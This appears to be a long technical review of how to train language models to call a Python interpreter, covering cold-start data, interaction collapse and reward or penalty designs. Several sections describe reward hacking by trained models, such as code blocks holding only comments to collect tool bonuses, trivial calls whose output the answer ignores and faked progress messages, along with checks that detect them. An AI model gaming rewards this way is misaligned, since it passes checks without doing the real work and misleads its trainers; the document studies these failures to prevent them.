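Training a model on the wrong examples can leave it no better off than training it on none. The best evidence comes from *ASTER* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a project from Huawei and two Chinese universities. *ASTER* compared five different starts for one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, each followed by reinforcement learning with otherwise identical settings. The model has 4 billion parameters and already reasons at length in text.

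| Start | What came before or replaced the examples | Tool calls during reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | No examples; reward for a correct answer | Drifted towards very few |
| ZeroForceTool | No examples; reward only for a correct answer in an attempt that used the tool | Rose, then fell back to shallow checks |
| ReTool | Text solutions with some calculations rewritten as code | Rose, then dropped to a low level |
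| DemyAgent | Whole attempts by a model specialised in coding | Reached about four per attempt |
| ASTER | 45,000 attempts by GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model | Stayed high throughout |

The ASTER start also led to the highest accuracy, while the ReTool and DemyAgent starts did no better than Zero. Yet a GPT-5 grader that judged planning, modelling, error handling and efficient tool use scored all three cold starts above Zero, so tool use that looks more competent doesn't guarantee better answers.

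ZeroForceTool shows the limits of simply requiring a tool call. A model can meet the requirement by solving the problem in text and running one short check at the end, and the ZeroForceTool model increasingly did this.

### Why short examples led to interaction collapse

Most ReTool and DemyAgent examples contain only one or two interpreter calls, and fewer than 2% contain more than ten. The ReTool examples also keep the structure of the text solutions they came from, so the code replaces some calculations but rarely determines the plan. A model that imitates these examples learns to call the interpreter once or twice and then finish.

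Reinforcement learning can't easily undo this habit, because it can reinforce only what the model samples. Suppose, for simplicity, that after each call the model makes another with a fixed probability. If its training examples average 1.5 calls, that probability is one third, and the model makes at least nine calls in (1/3)⁸ of its tool-using attempts, or one in 6,561. The ASTER runs used 1,024 attempts per step, so an attempt that long would occur about once every six steps. If the examples average ten calls, the probability is 0.9, and 43% of attempts reach nine calls.

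The original model also solved 72.7% of AIME 2025 without tools, so an attempt that reasons in text and calls the interpreter once to check will often get the full reward. A longer series of calls earns more reward only on problems where this shorter approach fails. This explanation fits the results but remains a hypothesis. In an online summary of the project, Zhang, He and colleagues say they are guessing that collapse comes from both the habits in the examples and the dynamics of training.

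Including short examples doesn't seem to be harmful in itself. About half of ASTER's 45,000 examples had at most one tool call, and only 4,000 had at least nine. Those 4,000 may have been enough for the model to make long attempts regularly.

### Why 4,000 examples beat 45,000

The five starts differ in more than the number of calls, since different models wrote the examples and the sets have different sizes. A second experiment removes some of these differences by splitting ASTER's own examples:

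| Calls per example | Number of examples | Rank by final accuracy on AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 9 | 4,000 | 1st |
| Any number | 45,000 | 2nd |
| At most 5 | 37,000 | 3rd |
| At most 1 | 22,000 | 4th |

The set with the fewest examples produced the best results. Its 4,000 examples each contain at least nine tool calls, for a total of at least 36,000, compared with at most 22,000 in the bottom set. The model trained on it also kept a higher entropy, meaning that its next tokens stayed less predictable, so it continued to try different approaches. In all the runs, the pattern of tool use during reinforcement learning stayed close to that of the examples.

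The number of supervised updates is another possible explanation. The model trained on each set for six passes in batches of 128, or about 190 updates for 4,000 examples and 2,100 for 45,000. The smaller set may have worked better partly because fewer updates disturbed the model's existing reasoning less. Training on a random 4,000 of the 45,000 examples would separate the two effects.

I would also not assume that more calls are always better. Hu and colleagues found that, on image questions, the model trained on the longest tool-using examples almost stopped using its tools. An image question rarely needs nine calls, but a hard competition problem may, so the number of calls in the examples should probably match the number that the task rewards.

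### Accuracy falls before it rises

ASTER's final recipe starts from the 4,000 long examples. The supervised stage made the model much worse at mathematics:

| Model and test | Untouched, text only | After cold start | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, AIME 2025 | 72.7% | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| 4B, BeyondAIME | 43.6% | 27.4% | 53.9% |
| 1.7B, AIME 2025 | 38.3% | 19.0% | 59.6% |

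Zhang, He and colleagues accepted this cold start's lower accuracy before reinforcement learning because they wanted a model that would keep exploring with the tool. A trainer who chose a cold start by that accuracy would probably have rejected this one.

Not all of the 12.3-point gain over the untouched model comes from the interpreter, since reinforcement learning also improves text reasoning. POLARIS-4B, a text-only model of the same size, scored 79.4% on the same test.

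The number of calls also fell during the first stage of reinforcement learning, then levelled off, and rose again when the researchers extended the context from 18,000 to 32,000 tokens. Meanwhile, the execution success rate gradually improved. A successful run can therefore include an early fall in calls, especially if the cold start taught the model to make more calls than it needs.

### How many calls to allow

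Zhang, He and colleagues took the model trained on long examples and ran reinforcement learning twice, once with a limit of 10 calls per attempt and once with 50. They then varied the limit during testing:

| Calls allowed in testing | Trained with up to 10 calls | Trained with up to 50 calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 51.5% | 32.3% |
| 256 | 77.7% | 83.0% |

The model trained with 50 calls did better when it had plenty of calls, but it scored 19 points lower than the other model when it had only two. It had presumably learned to spread its work over many small steps and couldn't finish in two. The call limit in training should therefore be close to the one users will have.

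*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) found the same crossing pattern with limits of two, four and eight calls. It also shows that a tight limit can stop a small model from learning to use the tool. With a limit of two calls, a 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly wrote any code and averaged 10.3% over seven mathematics tests, compared with 10.6% with no interpreter. With a limit of four it wrote much more code and averaged 16.3%, and with 20 it averaged 17.2%. These differences might vary between runs, but the increase from two to four calls is large.

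A high limit on calls has little effect if the limit on length is tight. A model that makes 50 calls in 18,000 tokens has an average of only 360 tokens per call for its reasoning, code and output. This may be why the number of calls in ASTER rose when the context grew. Raising the call limit also doesn't fix every failing run. Shang and colleagues allowed ten calls in the first two stages of training and 15 in the last. When their run collapsed after its peak, they raised the limit to 20, but it didn't help.

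### Teaching only the format

Shang and colleagues took the opposite approach to ASTER in their supervised stage by leaving out worked mathematical reasoning. They taught their 14-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, format requests and make basic use of a coding tool. The data consisted of 165,000 examples of tool calls (48,000 adapted from programming exercises), 30,000 of following instructions and 27,000 of ordinary chat.

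The resulting model solved 3.3% of AIME 2024 and none of AIME 2025. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning, its scores rose to 72.1% and 64.2%, and by the end of training they reached 80.6% and 69.8%. Shang and colleagues wanted to avoid restricting the model to someone else's way of reasoning. Its first answers were also only about 1,000 tokens long, so they could begin with a limit of 8,000 tokens, which kept compute low.

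*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) supports the idea with evidence from school word problems, where a few examples that taught only the form of an answer prepared models for reinforcement learning better than correct worked solutions did. The paper doesn't test whether the same holds for code.

Differences between the starting models may explain why the two recipes seem to conflict. Shang and colleagues began with a base model that hadn't yet learned to reason at length, so answering in text was a weak alternative to using code. ASTER began with a model that could already solve most AIME problems in text, and knowing the format isn't enough to make such a model use code instead. Cheng and colleagues' Qwen3-30B-Thinking fits this pattern, since it almost never called Python when it was available. No published experiment has tested this explanation by applying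 both recipes to both kinds of model.

Shang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with no additional supervised stage. Their model scored 69.4% on AIME 2024, against 67.0% for Feng and colleagues' model of the same size, which had first learned from worked examples of reasoning. But Shang and colleagues' model also trained for 700 steps instead of 400 and learned from filtered attempts, so the comparison is weak evidence against using worked examples.

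### Choosing problems that the model can learn from

A cold start doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning will add much. In experiments by Chen, Liu and colleagues, reinforcement learning on all 107 kinds of task at once raised accuracy by only 3.4 points, averaged over the three model sizes and over both the training and test tasks. Many problems were too easy or too hard to produce groups with both right and wrong answers.

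They therefore sorted the problems by "improvement potential". For each problem, the model from the cold start gave 20 answers, five under each of four arrangements that ranged from text alone to guided use of the interpreter. If a share *p* of the answers was correct, the potential was

potential = 4*p*(1 − *p*)

A problem scores 1 with ten correct answers, 0.36 with two, and 0 with none. These differences matter because each training group had five attempts. When each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct, 94% of groups contain both right and wrong answers, compared with only 41% when the chance is 10%.

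Training began with the quarter of problems that had the highest potential and added another quarter every 150 steps, though the last quarter contributed little. The average gain rose from 3.4 to 9.3 points. The 14B model's accuracy on the test tasks was 63.6% without ordering, 66.4% with problems ordered by difficulty, and 72.4% with problems ordered by potential.

The curriculum is used during reinforcement learning, but it depends on the cold start, because no problem has high potential for a model that never succeeds. These results concern accuracy, so it is unclear whether the curriculum would also keep models from abandoning the tool.

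### Starting without examples

Li, Zou and Liu showed that a model can learn to use code without a cold start. *Agent RL Scaling Law*, from May 2025, extends this result to base models that don't specialise in mathematics. The share of answers with code fell at first and then rose, reaching 89% for the 7-billion-parameter model. That model's average accuracy on three tests was 52.3%, compared with 39.1% for SimpleRL-Zero, a model of the same size trained without tools.

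The models never learned long interactions, though. More than 90% of the correct answers with code used a single call, even when the limit allowed more. The paper suggests that early attempts with several calls scored badly because the code was poor, so training favored a single working call. Starting without examples therefore avoided tool abandonment in these runs, but it led to nearly the same behavior as interaction collapse.

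Models that reason at length need more than a prompt that mentions the interpreter, because such a prompt may not affect their reasoning at all. In *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen3-4B model that ASTER used, with ordinary reinforcement learning and a prompt about tools. The model made virtually no tool calls while thinking.

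Their method, DART, inserts the calls during training:

1. The model first writes two ordinary attempts at the problem.
2. The software looks for points just after the end of a clause where the model is most uncertain about what comes next, ignoring the last fifth of each attempt.
3. At one of these points, it inserts a hint that ends by opening a code block, so the model has to write Python.
4. The interpreter runs the code, and the model continues to an answer. The software creates two such continuations.
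5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 twice more, which gives eight attempts that share some of their text.

The shared text makes it possible to assign credit more precisely. Each segment of the tree has a value, *r*, equal to the share of attempts passing through it that end correctly. Its advantage is

A = (*r* − *r* of the whole tree) + (*r* − *r* of the segment before it)

In a small tree, one shared opening might lead to two continuations, one in text that fails and one with code that succeeds. The opening has a value of 0.5, the same as the whole tree, so its advantage is zero. The code continuation gets (1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5) = +1 and the text continuation gets −1, so the code gets credit only for raising the value from 0.5 to 1.

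At the beginning of training, some attempt with code already succeeded where all the text attempts failed on 36% of the problems. The model could use Python well but didn't do so unprompted. After training, without any hints, it made 9.5 calls per problem on AIME 2025:

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Accuracy on AIME 2025 | Calls while reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.4% | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning in text | 61.5% | 0 |
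| ReTool examples, then reinforcement learning | 20.1% | 1.4 |
| Reward for early code | 63.9% | 8.1 |
| DART | 65.6% | 9.5 |

The untouched model scores far below the 72.7% in the ASTER paper because Li, Xu and colleagues limited answers to about 16,000 tokens, so the two papers' scores aren't comparable. In this table, the model trained on ReTool's examples, which contain short reasoning, never regained its ability to think at length. DART's advantage over text-only training was about four points. With the larger Qwen3-8B, training with the reward for early code scored 61.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 57.6% for DART, but manual inspection found many pointless calls in the attempts of the model trained with that reward.

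Hints can also help create training examples. In CoRT, researchers placed one sentence about using several Python calls at the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On 100 problems, this raised the share of attempts that included code from 50% to 90%. They then edited 30 solutions by hand, adding one kind of hint where the model began a tedious calculation and another where it started to recheck Python's arithmetic.

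A 32-billion-parameter model trained on those 30 examples averaged 77.8% over five tests, barely above the original model's 77.5%, but used about 30% fewer tokens. After further supervised training on a selection of its own attempts, it scored 81.3%. A model trained on 800 attempts with only the opening hint scored 81.8%, although it used code mostly to check its text. Using code only as a check may waste tokens without lowering accuracy, which is a reason to confirm that interaction collapse lowers accuracy before trying to fix it.

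### Clean examples or repaired errors

ASTER kept only examples that had a correct answer and no failed calls. Hong and colleagues applied a similar filter for DeepEyesV2. This avoids teaching the model to write broken code, but it also removes every example of a crash followed by a repair. The model will soon need to make such repairs. If 80% of its calls succeed and it makes ten per attempt, 89% of its attempts will contain at least one error.

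The filter also removes long attempts more often than short ones. If 95% of the teacher's calls run without errors, 95% of its one-call attempts pass, but only 63% of its nine-call attempts do. Requiring every call to run therefore makes it harder to collect examples with many calls.

One solution is to keep failed calls and their error messages in the training examples but exclude the failed calls' tokens from the loss, so that the model learns to write the repair but not the mistake. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (Ouyang, Hou et al., 2026) does this for a 4-billion-parameter model that analyses satellite data by writing code. The full method raised the model's accuracy to 65.9%, compared with 43.8% for an untrained 32-billion-parameter model, but that figure also includes the effect of reinforcement learning with several extra rewards.

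*AgentMath* collects repairs from real failures. When a program crashes during the preparation of the examples, a stronger model diagnoses the error, repairs the code, reruns it and continues the solution. A small share of these repairs goes into the training set.

Direct comparisons have had mixed results. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) found that, in a test of calls to online services, examples with self-correction helped most on the harder tasks. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) reports a significant drop when repaired attempts were left out of supervised training, but the averages over four tests were 28.84% with them and 28.77% without. The repaired attempts helped slightly on three tests and hurt on AIME 2024, where a single problem could account for the whole difference.

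*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training models on artificial errors and their corrections didn't teach them to correct their own mistakes. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on multiplication and sudoku, with one to four of these errors in 20% of the examples. They had to notice their mistakes themselves, whereas a crash comes with an error message, so the result is probably more relevant to code that runs and returns a wrong number than to code that crashes.

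Repaired attempts also differ from attempts that end in a wrong answer. When Chen, Liu and colleagues added as many wrong attempts as correct ones to their examples, accuracy fell and became less stable.

No published study appears to compare clean and repaired examples for a code interpreter and then follow both models through reinforcement learning. Until one does, a sensible compromise is to use mostly clean examples, add a small share of real crashes and repairs, and exclude the failed calls from the loss. A trainer can test this with little compute by training one model on examples with repairs and another on the same number without them, then measuring how often each reaches a correct answer after an error.

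### What to measure on the starting model

Whether to teach tool use first should depend on how the model behaves under training conditions, with the same interpreter and the same random sampling. A few hundred training problems with eight attempts each are enough for a first look. They are worth running under three prompts: a text-only prompt, the normal tool prompt, and one with a hint that encourages code. Besides accuracy, the trainer should record the code ratio, malformed requests, the execution success rate, calls per attempt, and what happens after an error.

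| What the starting model does | Reasonable first choice |
| --- | --- |
| Often uses code, most of it runs, and code scores about as well as text | No cold start |
| Writes sensible code but garbles the request | A short stage that teaches only the format |
| Rarely uses code, but does well with a hint | Hints during training, or examples made with hints |
| Stops after one call on problems that need several | Examples with many calls |
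| Writes code that often crashes and seldom repairs it | Examples of working code with some repairs |
| Gets correct results but ignores them | Examples that act on the results |

There is no established threshold for "often", although 40% of answers was enough for Li, Zou and Liu's model. Comparing the accuracy of code and text is more informative than the code ratio alone. In the choice model's example, code was 35% accurate and text 40% when half the calls ran. If a cold start raises the execution success rate from 50% to 80% and accuracy after a failure from 10% to 20%, code accuracy rises to 52%.

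The trainer should repeat the measurements after the cold start. ASTER shows that lower accuracy is acceptable at this point, but the model should make the intended number of calls, and many groups should contain both right and wrong answers. A short trial of reinforcement learning can then compare two candidate starts, but it should be long enough to reveal whether early trends in the number of calls reverse. Calls rose before they collapsed with ReTool's examples, and they dipped before they grew in the runs without a cold start.

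## Rewards and penalties for tool calls

During reinforcement learning, the reward determines which of the model's initial habits become more common, so changing the reward is an obvious response when tool use falls. Researchers have tried penalizing code that crashes, rewarding calls to the interpreter, penalizing needless calls, and giving credit for partial progress. Some of these rewards can make a model switch from code to text even faster than a reward for correct answers alone.

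### Rewarding only the answer

Shang and colleagues make the most detailed case for rewarding only the outcome. They argue that penalties for tool errors, besides needing extra tuning and risking reward hacking, can hold back exploration early in training, when the model still reasons poorly. They also tried favouring correct attempts without repetitive text, but their filter caught useful behaviour too, such as two similar calls with different inputs that checked a result, and reasoning scores fell. They therefore reward only the answer and handle crashes by choosing which correct attempts to train on.

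Their results show that outcome reward alone can be enough for a 14-billion-parameter model, but not that a penalty would have been worse, because neither of the runs they compared used one.

Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CodeDance*, provide a side-by-side comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images by writing Python, and tested it on seven benchmarks:

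| Training | Average accuracy | Average turns | Calls that ran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cold start only | 62.6% | 1.71 | 96% |
| Reward for answer and format | 66.8% | 1.42 | 97% |
| The same, plus a bonus for tool calls in correct attempts | 65.6% | 2.26 | 97% |
| The same, plus a bonus that depends on difficulty | 67.5% | 1.38 | 91% |
| The same, plus the difficulty bonus and a penalty for failed turns | 68.1% | about 1.4 | 99% |

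With the plain reward, the average number of turns on one visual search test fell from 2.01 to 1.00, while accuracy rose by two points. No average in the paper's comparison is below 1, so the count probably includes the final answer, and 1.00 probably means the model made no tool calls. The reward in the last row produced the best accuracy, but apparently not by keeping the model using its tool, since that version also averaged 1.00 turns on three of the tests.

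### Penalties for code that fails

Li and colleagues tested the simplest penalty, which subtracted 0.5 from an attempt's reward if its code didn't run. Correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1. The penalty didn't improve the performance of their 1.5-billion-parameter model. They suspected that it encouraged overly simple code, which rarely crashes but also solves less, but they reported no measurements of the code's complexity.

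GRPO's normalisation makes such a penalty much stronger than it looks. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct, and one of them contains code that crashed. Seven attempts earn 1 and the other earns 0.5. The mean is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is 0.165, so the advantages are

(0.5 − 0.9375) / 0.165 = −2.65 for the attempt with the crash, and (1 − 0.9375) / 0.165 = +0.38 for each of the others

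These are the same advantages as in a group with seven correct answers and one wrong one. The group would have had no effect on the model without the penalty, so its only effect now is to train the model to avoid the code that failed. A penalty of 0.05 would give the same advantages, so making the penalty smaller doesn't help.

The other seven attempts determine what the model does instead. If they all contain working code, the update favours that code. But a text-only answer can't crash, so it never incurs the penalty. If three of the seven are text-only, each of those three gets +0.38, while the five attempts with code average −0.23.

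Problems that the model can't solve have the same effect. If four attempts crash and four give wrong answers in text, their rewards are −1.5 and −1, and their advantages are −1 and +1. Under outcome reward alone, all eight attempts would get the same reward, so their advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

The choice model shows how much better the code then has to be. Right and wrong answers are 2 points apart in this scheme, so a penalty of 0.5 is worth 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If *c* is the penalty on that scale, code breaks even with text when

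e = (p_text − r + c) / (a − r + c)

With the earlier accuracies (a = 0.6, r = 0.1 and p_text = 0.4), the penalty raises the break-even execution success rate from 60% to 73%. A model whose code runs 70% of the time would use more code under outcome reward and less under the penalty.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes the general problem that an added reward can dominate the advantages even when it is small compared with the total. In its experiments, agents that earned a reward for predictions collapsed, but comparison runs with the same penalty and the same early groups of failures never did, so the penalty and early failures may not be enough to predict collapse.

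There are two ways to soften the penalty. The first is to skip dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages in the first example then become −0.44 and +0.06, and a penalty of 0.05 gives about −0.04 and +0.01, so the size of the penalty affects the advantages again.

The second approach is to penalise only the turn that failed. Song and colleagues subtract 0.5 from a turn whose code fails and pass a fifth of that penalty back to the previous turn. If the code crashes and the model then repairs it and answers, the repair turn isn't penalised for the crash, as it would be if the whole attempt lost points. Removing this penalty lowered the share of calls that ran successfully from 99% to 91%, while accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. A text-only turn still can't incur the penalty, so text remains the safer choice.

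### Bonuses for calling the tool

Hong and colleagues trained a model with a bonus for tool calls, and it ended up writing placeholder comments. Song and colleagues saw the same behavior with a similar bonus, even though theirs required a correct answer. In one attempt, the model correctly answered 5 and added a code block containing only a comment that no code was needed. The software recorded a tool success rate of 100% and a total score of 1.8, even though it marked the attempt down for its format.

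Restricting the bonus doesn't remove this loophole. Take the earlier example in which half the calls run, code is 35% accurate and text is 40% accurate, and add a bonus of 0.15. The table shows the average reward for three ways of answering:

| What earns the bonus | Text only | Real code | Text plus a block of comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any call | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| A call that runs | 0.400 | 0.425 | 0.550 |
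| A call in a correct attempt | 0.400 | 0.403 | 0.460 |

Each bonus makes real code score higher than plain text, but code containing only comments always scores highest because it never crashes and doesn't change the accuracy of the text answer. A larger bonus wouldn't change this ranking as long as text is more accurate than real code.

A bonus can therefore give the model some practice with real code, but only until the model starts making empty calls. If code becomes more accurate than text before then, a bonus for correct attempts favours real code. This is a reason to use a bonus briefly after a cold start and then phase it out.

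*Tool-R1* (2025) uses a bonus of the second kind, based on the share of code blocks that parse and the share that run without errors. A block containing only comments passes both tests. If a model writes a program that crashes and then repairs it, only half of its blocks have run without errors, so it gets a smaller bonus than if it had written only simple code that ran the first time.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PyVision-RL*, chose the third kind to prevent interaction collapse in models that analyse images and videos with Python. Each call adds 0.1 to the reward if the final answer is correct:

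R = 1 + 0.1 × number of calls for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one

When Zhao and colleagues trained their image model, accuracy and the average number of calls both rose. But the bonus for tool calls can also penalize correct attempts that make fewer calls. If eight attempts are correct, and seven make two calls while one makes none, ordinary GRPO gives the text-only attempt an advantage of −2.65. This is the reverse of the ToRL example. To reduce the penalty, Zhao and colleagues dropped the division by the standard deviation, which changes the advantage here to −0.175. They also train on the groups whose rewards vary most, which contain fewer correct attempts with negative advantages.

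A stricter rule gives no credit unless the model used the tool. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) applies this rule to a model that writes tools, because text-only answers wouldn't show whether the tools work. The rule is less useful for an ordinary problem-solving model, since ASTER's run that required tool use ended with the model making shallow checks.

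### Detecting calls that do nothing

A Python parser can easily identify some empty calls, such as programs that consist only of comments, and the software can exclude them from the count. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) applies similar checks to agents that run shell commands. One of its rewards required repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, but an agent could satisfy the judge by rerunning the same test several times. To prevent this, the paper scores each step 0 or −1, with −1 for faults such as consecutive repeats and commands that do nothing. Because the highest score is 0, the model can't gain points from the check itself.

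No such list can be complete, since a model that has already worked out the answer 142 can write `print(142)`. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls the broader problem tool-call hacking, in which the model satisfies the rewards for format and correctness but its reasoning and answer don't depend on what the tool returned. One sign is that meaningfully changing the tool's output doesn't change the answer.

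A trainer can test whether a model uses its tool results by altering them in a sample of stored attempts, for example by changing 142 to 152, and letting the model continue from the altered result. If the model neither uses the new number nor flags it as doubtful, it probably wasn't using the call's result. A model that flags the conflict and checks again passes the test, even if its final answer is 142.

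### Making the bonus depend on difficulty

Song and colleagues' best reward pays more for working code on hard problems. If μ is the share of correct attempts in the group, the bonus is a multiple *d* of the share of calls that ran, where

d = 1 / (1 + exp(−4 × (0.5 − μ))) − 0.2

The bonus is 0.68 when every attempt in the group is wrong, 0.30 when half are correct, and −0.08 when all are correct. It becomes a penalty once about 85% are correct. Wrong attempts receive half as much. Without the −0.2 term, the number of turns kept rising during training, with little gain in accuracy.

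A model can still hack the formula. When no response in the group solves a problem, a wrong answer with a block of comments gets 0.34. When every response solves it, a response whose code runs loses 0.08, while one whose code crashes loses nothing because none of its calls ran. The separate penalty for failed turns addresses the second case.

### Penalties for needless calls

Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, worked on the opposite problem, models that call Python for sums they could do in text. Their penalty applies only to correct attempts on easy problems, and it increases with the number of calls *N*:

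penalty ∝ sin(π/2 × N / N_max)

With a limit of four calls, the first call brings 38% of the maximum penalty and the first two together bring 71%, so early calls add the most. The threshold for an "easy" problem is low. The model only has to solve it in more than 20% of its attempts, so four correct answers in a group of 16 are enough.

Adding this penalty to the reward would cause the normalisation problem again, because in a group of correct answers the rewards would differ only by the number of calls. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* had already reported this problem with a bonus for writing code early, which penalised about half of the correct answers for using code later than average. It solved this by adjusting the advantage after normalisation and capping the adjustment at a fraction of the advantage for correctness. If all answers are correct, that advantage is zero, so the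 adjustment is also zero.

Fang and Sun use a similar cap. They compute separate advantages for correctness and efficiency, limit the efficiency advantage to 99% of the correctness advantage, and multiply the limited value by 0.9 before adding it. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, a correct attempt keeps at least about 11% of its correctness advantage, however many calls it made.

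| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, AdaTIR | Calls, GRPO | Calls, AdaTIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 91.0% | 92.8% | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| AMC 2023 | 74.7% | 72.3% | 1.44 | 1.02 |
| AIME 2024 | 33.8% | 37.1% | 2.02 | 1.45 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.1% | 27.3% | 2.01 | 1.57 |

The model almost stopped using Python on school word problems but kept using it on most of the harder problems. With Python switched off, it also beat the GRPO model by 4.8 points on AIME 2024. Its decline in Python use therefore looks like the efficient kind.

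Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, collect evidence about whether the model needs the tool. Their method, EAPO, forbids tools in at least two of the 16 attempts at each problem. If *c* is the number of calls in an attempt and *m* the smallest number in any correct attempt, a correct answer on a mathematics problem earns

R = d + (1 − d) × exp(−(c − m))

Here *d* is the share of wrong attempts in the group, so extra calls reduce the reward less on hard problems. When one of the correct attempts used no tools, a correct answer with one call gets a reward of 0.53 if 12 of the 16 attempts are correct, and 0.84 if only four are. The first call is penalized only if some attempt succeeded without tools.

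EAPO had a modest effect on code use. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 63.5% accuracy on five mathematics tests with EAPO, compared with 60.2% with GRPO, and made 0.99 calls per problem instead of 0.96. It still called a tool about once per GSM8K problem. Nearly all of the reduction in calls came from questions that required searching, where calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08.

### Could these penalties restart abandonment?

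AdaTIR's cap guarantees that correct attempts keep a positive advantage when some of the group is wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that code keeps its lead over text. Suppose four attempts use one call each and three of them are correct, while four use text and two of those are correct. Code is more accurate, 75% against 50%. The advantages are as follows:

| | Correctness alone | With AdaTIR's penalty |
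| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct with code | +0.77 | +0.08 |
| Correct in text | +0.77 | +1.46 |
| Wrong, either way | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Average over attempts with code | +0.26 | −0.26 |
| Average over attempts in text | −0.26 | +0.09 |

The penalty reverses the comparison, so the group now pushes the model towards the less accurate method.

EAPO can have the same effect. Suppose 11 of 14 attempts with one tool call are correct, and so is one of two attempts without tools. Code is more accurate than text (79% versus 50%) but earns a lower average reward (0.41 versus 0.50). The tool-free attempts come from a prompt that forbids tools, so the model may partly associate text answers with that prompt, which would weaken the effect.

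Fang and Sun's experiments show some signs of this risk. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the penalty added directly to the reward, without the cap, its calls on AIME 2024 fell from 0.90 to 0.33 per problem. Its accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0% on AIME 2025 but rose slightly on AIME 2024. Training became unstable near step 1,100. With the cap, the model made 0.50 calls per problem on AIME 2024, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed at 26.7%. Each test has only 30 problems, so the drop in accuracy amounts to two problems, but the fall in calls is large.

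Even with the capped version, the model sometimes skipped useful calls. Fang and Sun sorted the failures of their main models, leaving out problems that both the GRPO and AdaTIR models failed. On AIME, missing tool calls accounted for 8.1% of the GRPO model's failures and 26.5% of the AdaTIR model's. Distraction by errors or unexpected tool output accounted for 57.7% of the GRPO model's failures and 38.2% of the AdaTIR model's.

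Both methods protect tool use on hard problems, but much of the early training signal comes from easy ones, where attempts with broken code already tend to score lower than text-only attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that strong penalties early in training can produce models that avoid tools, and the OTC-PO run that ended with no tool calls is consistent with this. It would be safer to add the penalty only after most of the code runs and the model does better with the interpreter than without it. A trainer can also compare the average advantages of code and text attempts in each group before and after the penalty, and weaken the penalty if it often reverses which is higher.

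### Credit for partial progress

Most of these schemes do little to help a model whose programs all fail, because it has no successful attempts to learn from. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) faced this problem when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 12 data-science competitions. Their original reward gave the same score to a program that failed while loading the data as to one that failed while saving its predictions.

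Their solution works in four steps:

1. The model writes a program.
2. A frozen copy of the original model adds print statements after stages such as importing libraries, loading data and training.
3. The software runs the program and looks for the expected messages in the output.
4. A failed program scores −10, plus 0.1 for each of up to seven messages. A valid submission receives its actual competition score instead, usually between −1 and 1.

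A program that imports its libraries, loads the data and then crashes scores −9.8. The model being trained doesn't write the print statements, because if it did, it would probably learn to add them without doing the work. Even faking all seven would gain it only 0.7 points, compared with about ten for a valid submission.

Average scores rose faster with this partial credit, and the best solutions were 22% better than those from the same training without it. In one competition, a run without it never produced a valid submission. The model gradually moved from fixing import and loading errors to improving its methods.

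Yang and colleagues used PPO. Their protection against faked messages would be weaker under GRPO, because the large gap between the rewards for failure and success would help only in groups that contain a valid submission. If all eight programs in a group fail, four with a reward of −9.9 and four with −9.8, GRPO turns the difference of 0.1 into advantages of −1 and +1. This is helpful if the four higher-scoring programs really loaded the data, but programs that faked the message would also get +1.

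Ding and colleagues' partial reward compares the code in wrong attempts with the code in correct ones, so it provides nothing when every attempt in the group fails.

A model can't enter these competitions with a text-only answer, so the study doesn't show whether partial credit prevents tool abandonment. On a mathematics problem, credit for code that gets part of the way would act like a higher accuracy after a failure (r). If the credit were worth 0.1 on average, r would rise from 0.1 to 0.2, and the break-even execution success rate would fall from 60% to 50%. But a model answering in text could then earn the same credit by adding a short program that imports a library and prints something, so the milestones for credit would have to depend on the actual calculation.

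### Which problems each reward prevents or causes

| Reward | What it can prevent | What it can cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers only | Empty calls made for points | Crashes that go unpunished in correct attempts; a switch to text while code is weak |
| Penalty on any attempt with failed code | Careless crashes | Text-only answers, trivial programs, blame for successful repairs |
| Penalty on the failed turn only | Crashes, without blaming the repair | A milder preference for text |
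| Bonus for any call | A falling code ratio | Blocks of comments, code that crashes |
| Bonus for calls that run | A falling code ratio, some crashes | Blocks of comments, trivial programs |
| Bonus per call in correct attempts | Interaction collapse | Padding with extra calls, penalties for short correct answers |
| No credit without a call | Text-only answers | One shallow check after the answer |
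| Bonus that depends on difficulty | Needless calls on easy problems | Empty calls on problems that the model can't solve |
| Penalty for extra calls on easy problems | Needless calls, distraction by errors | Loss of useful calls, renewed abandonment |
| Partial credit for milestones | Groups of failures that teach nothing | Faked milestones |

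## Selecting and cleaning the attempts used for training

A trainer can change which attempts the model learns from without changing the reward. The main methods for doing this were designed for problems other than tool abandonment. One is nearly the opposite problem, where the model keeps calling the interpreter but never learns to call it without errors.

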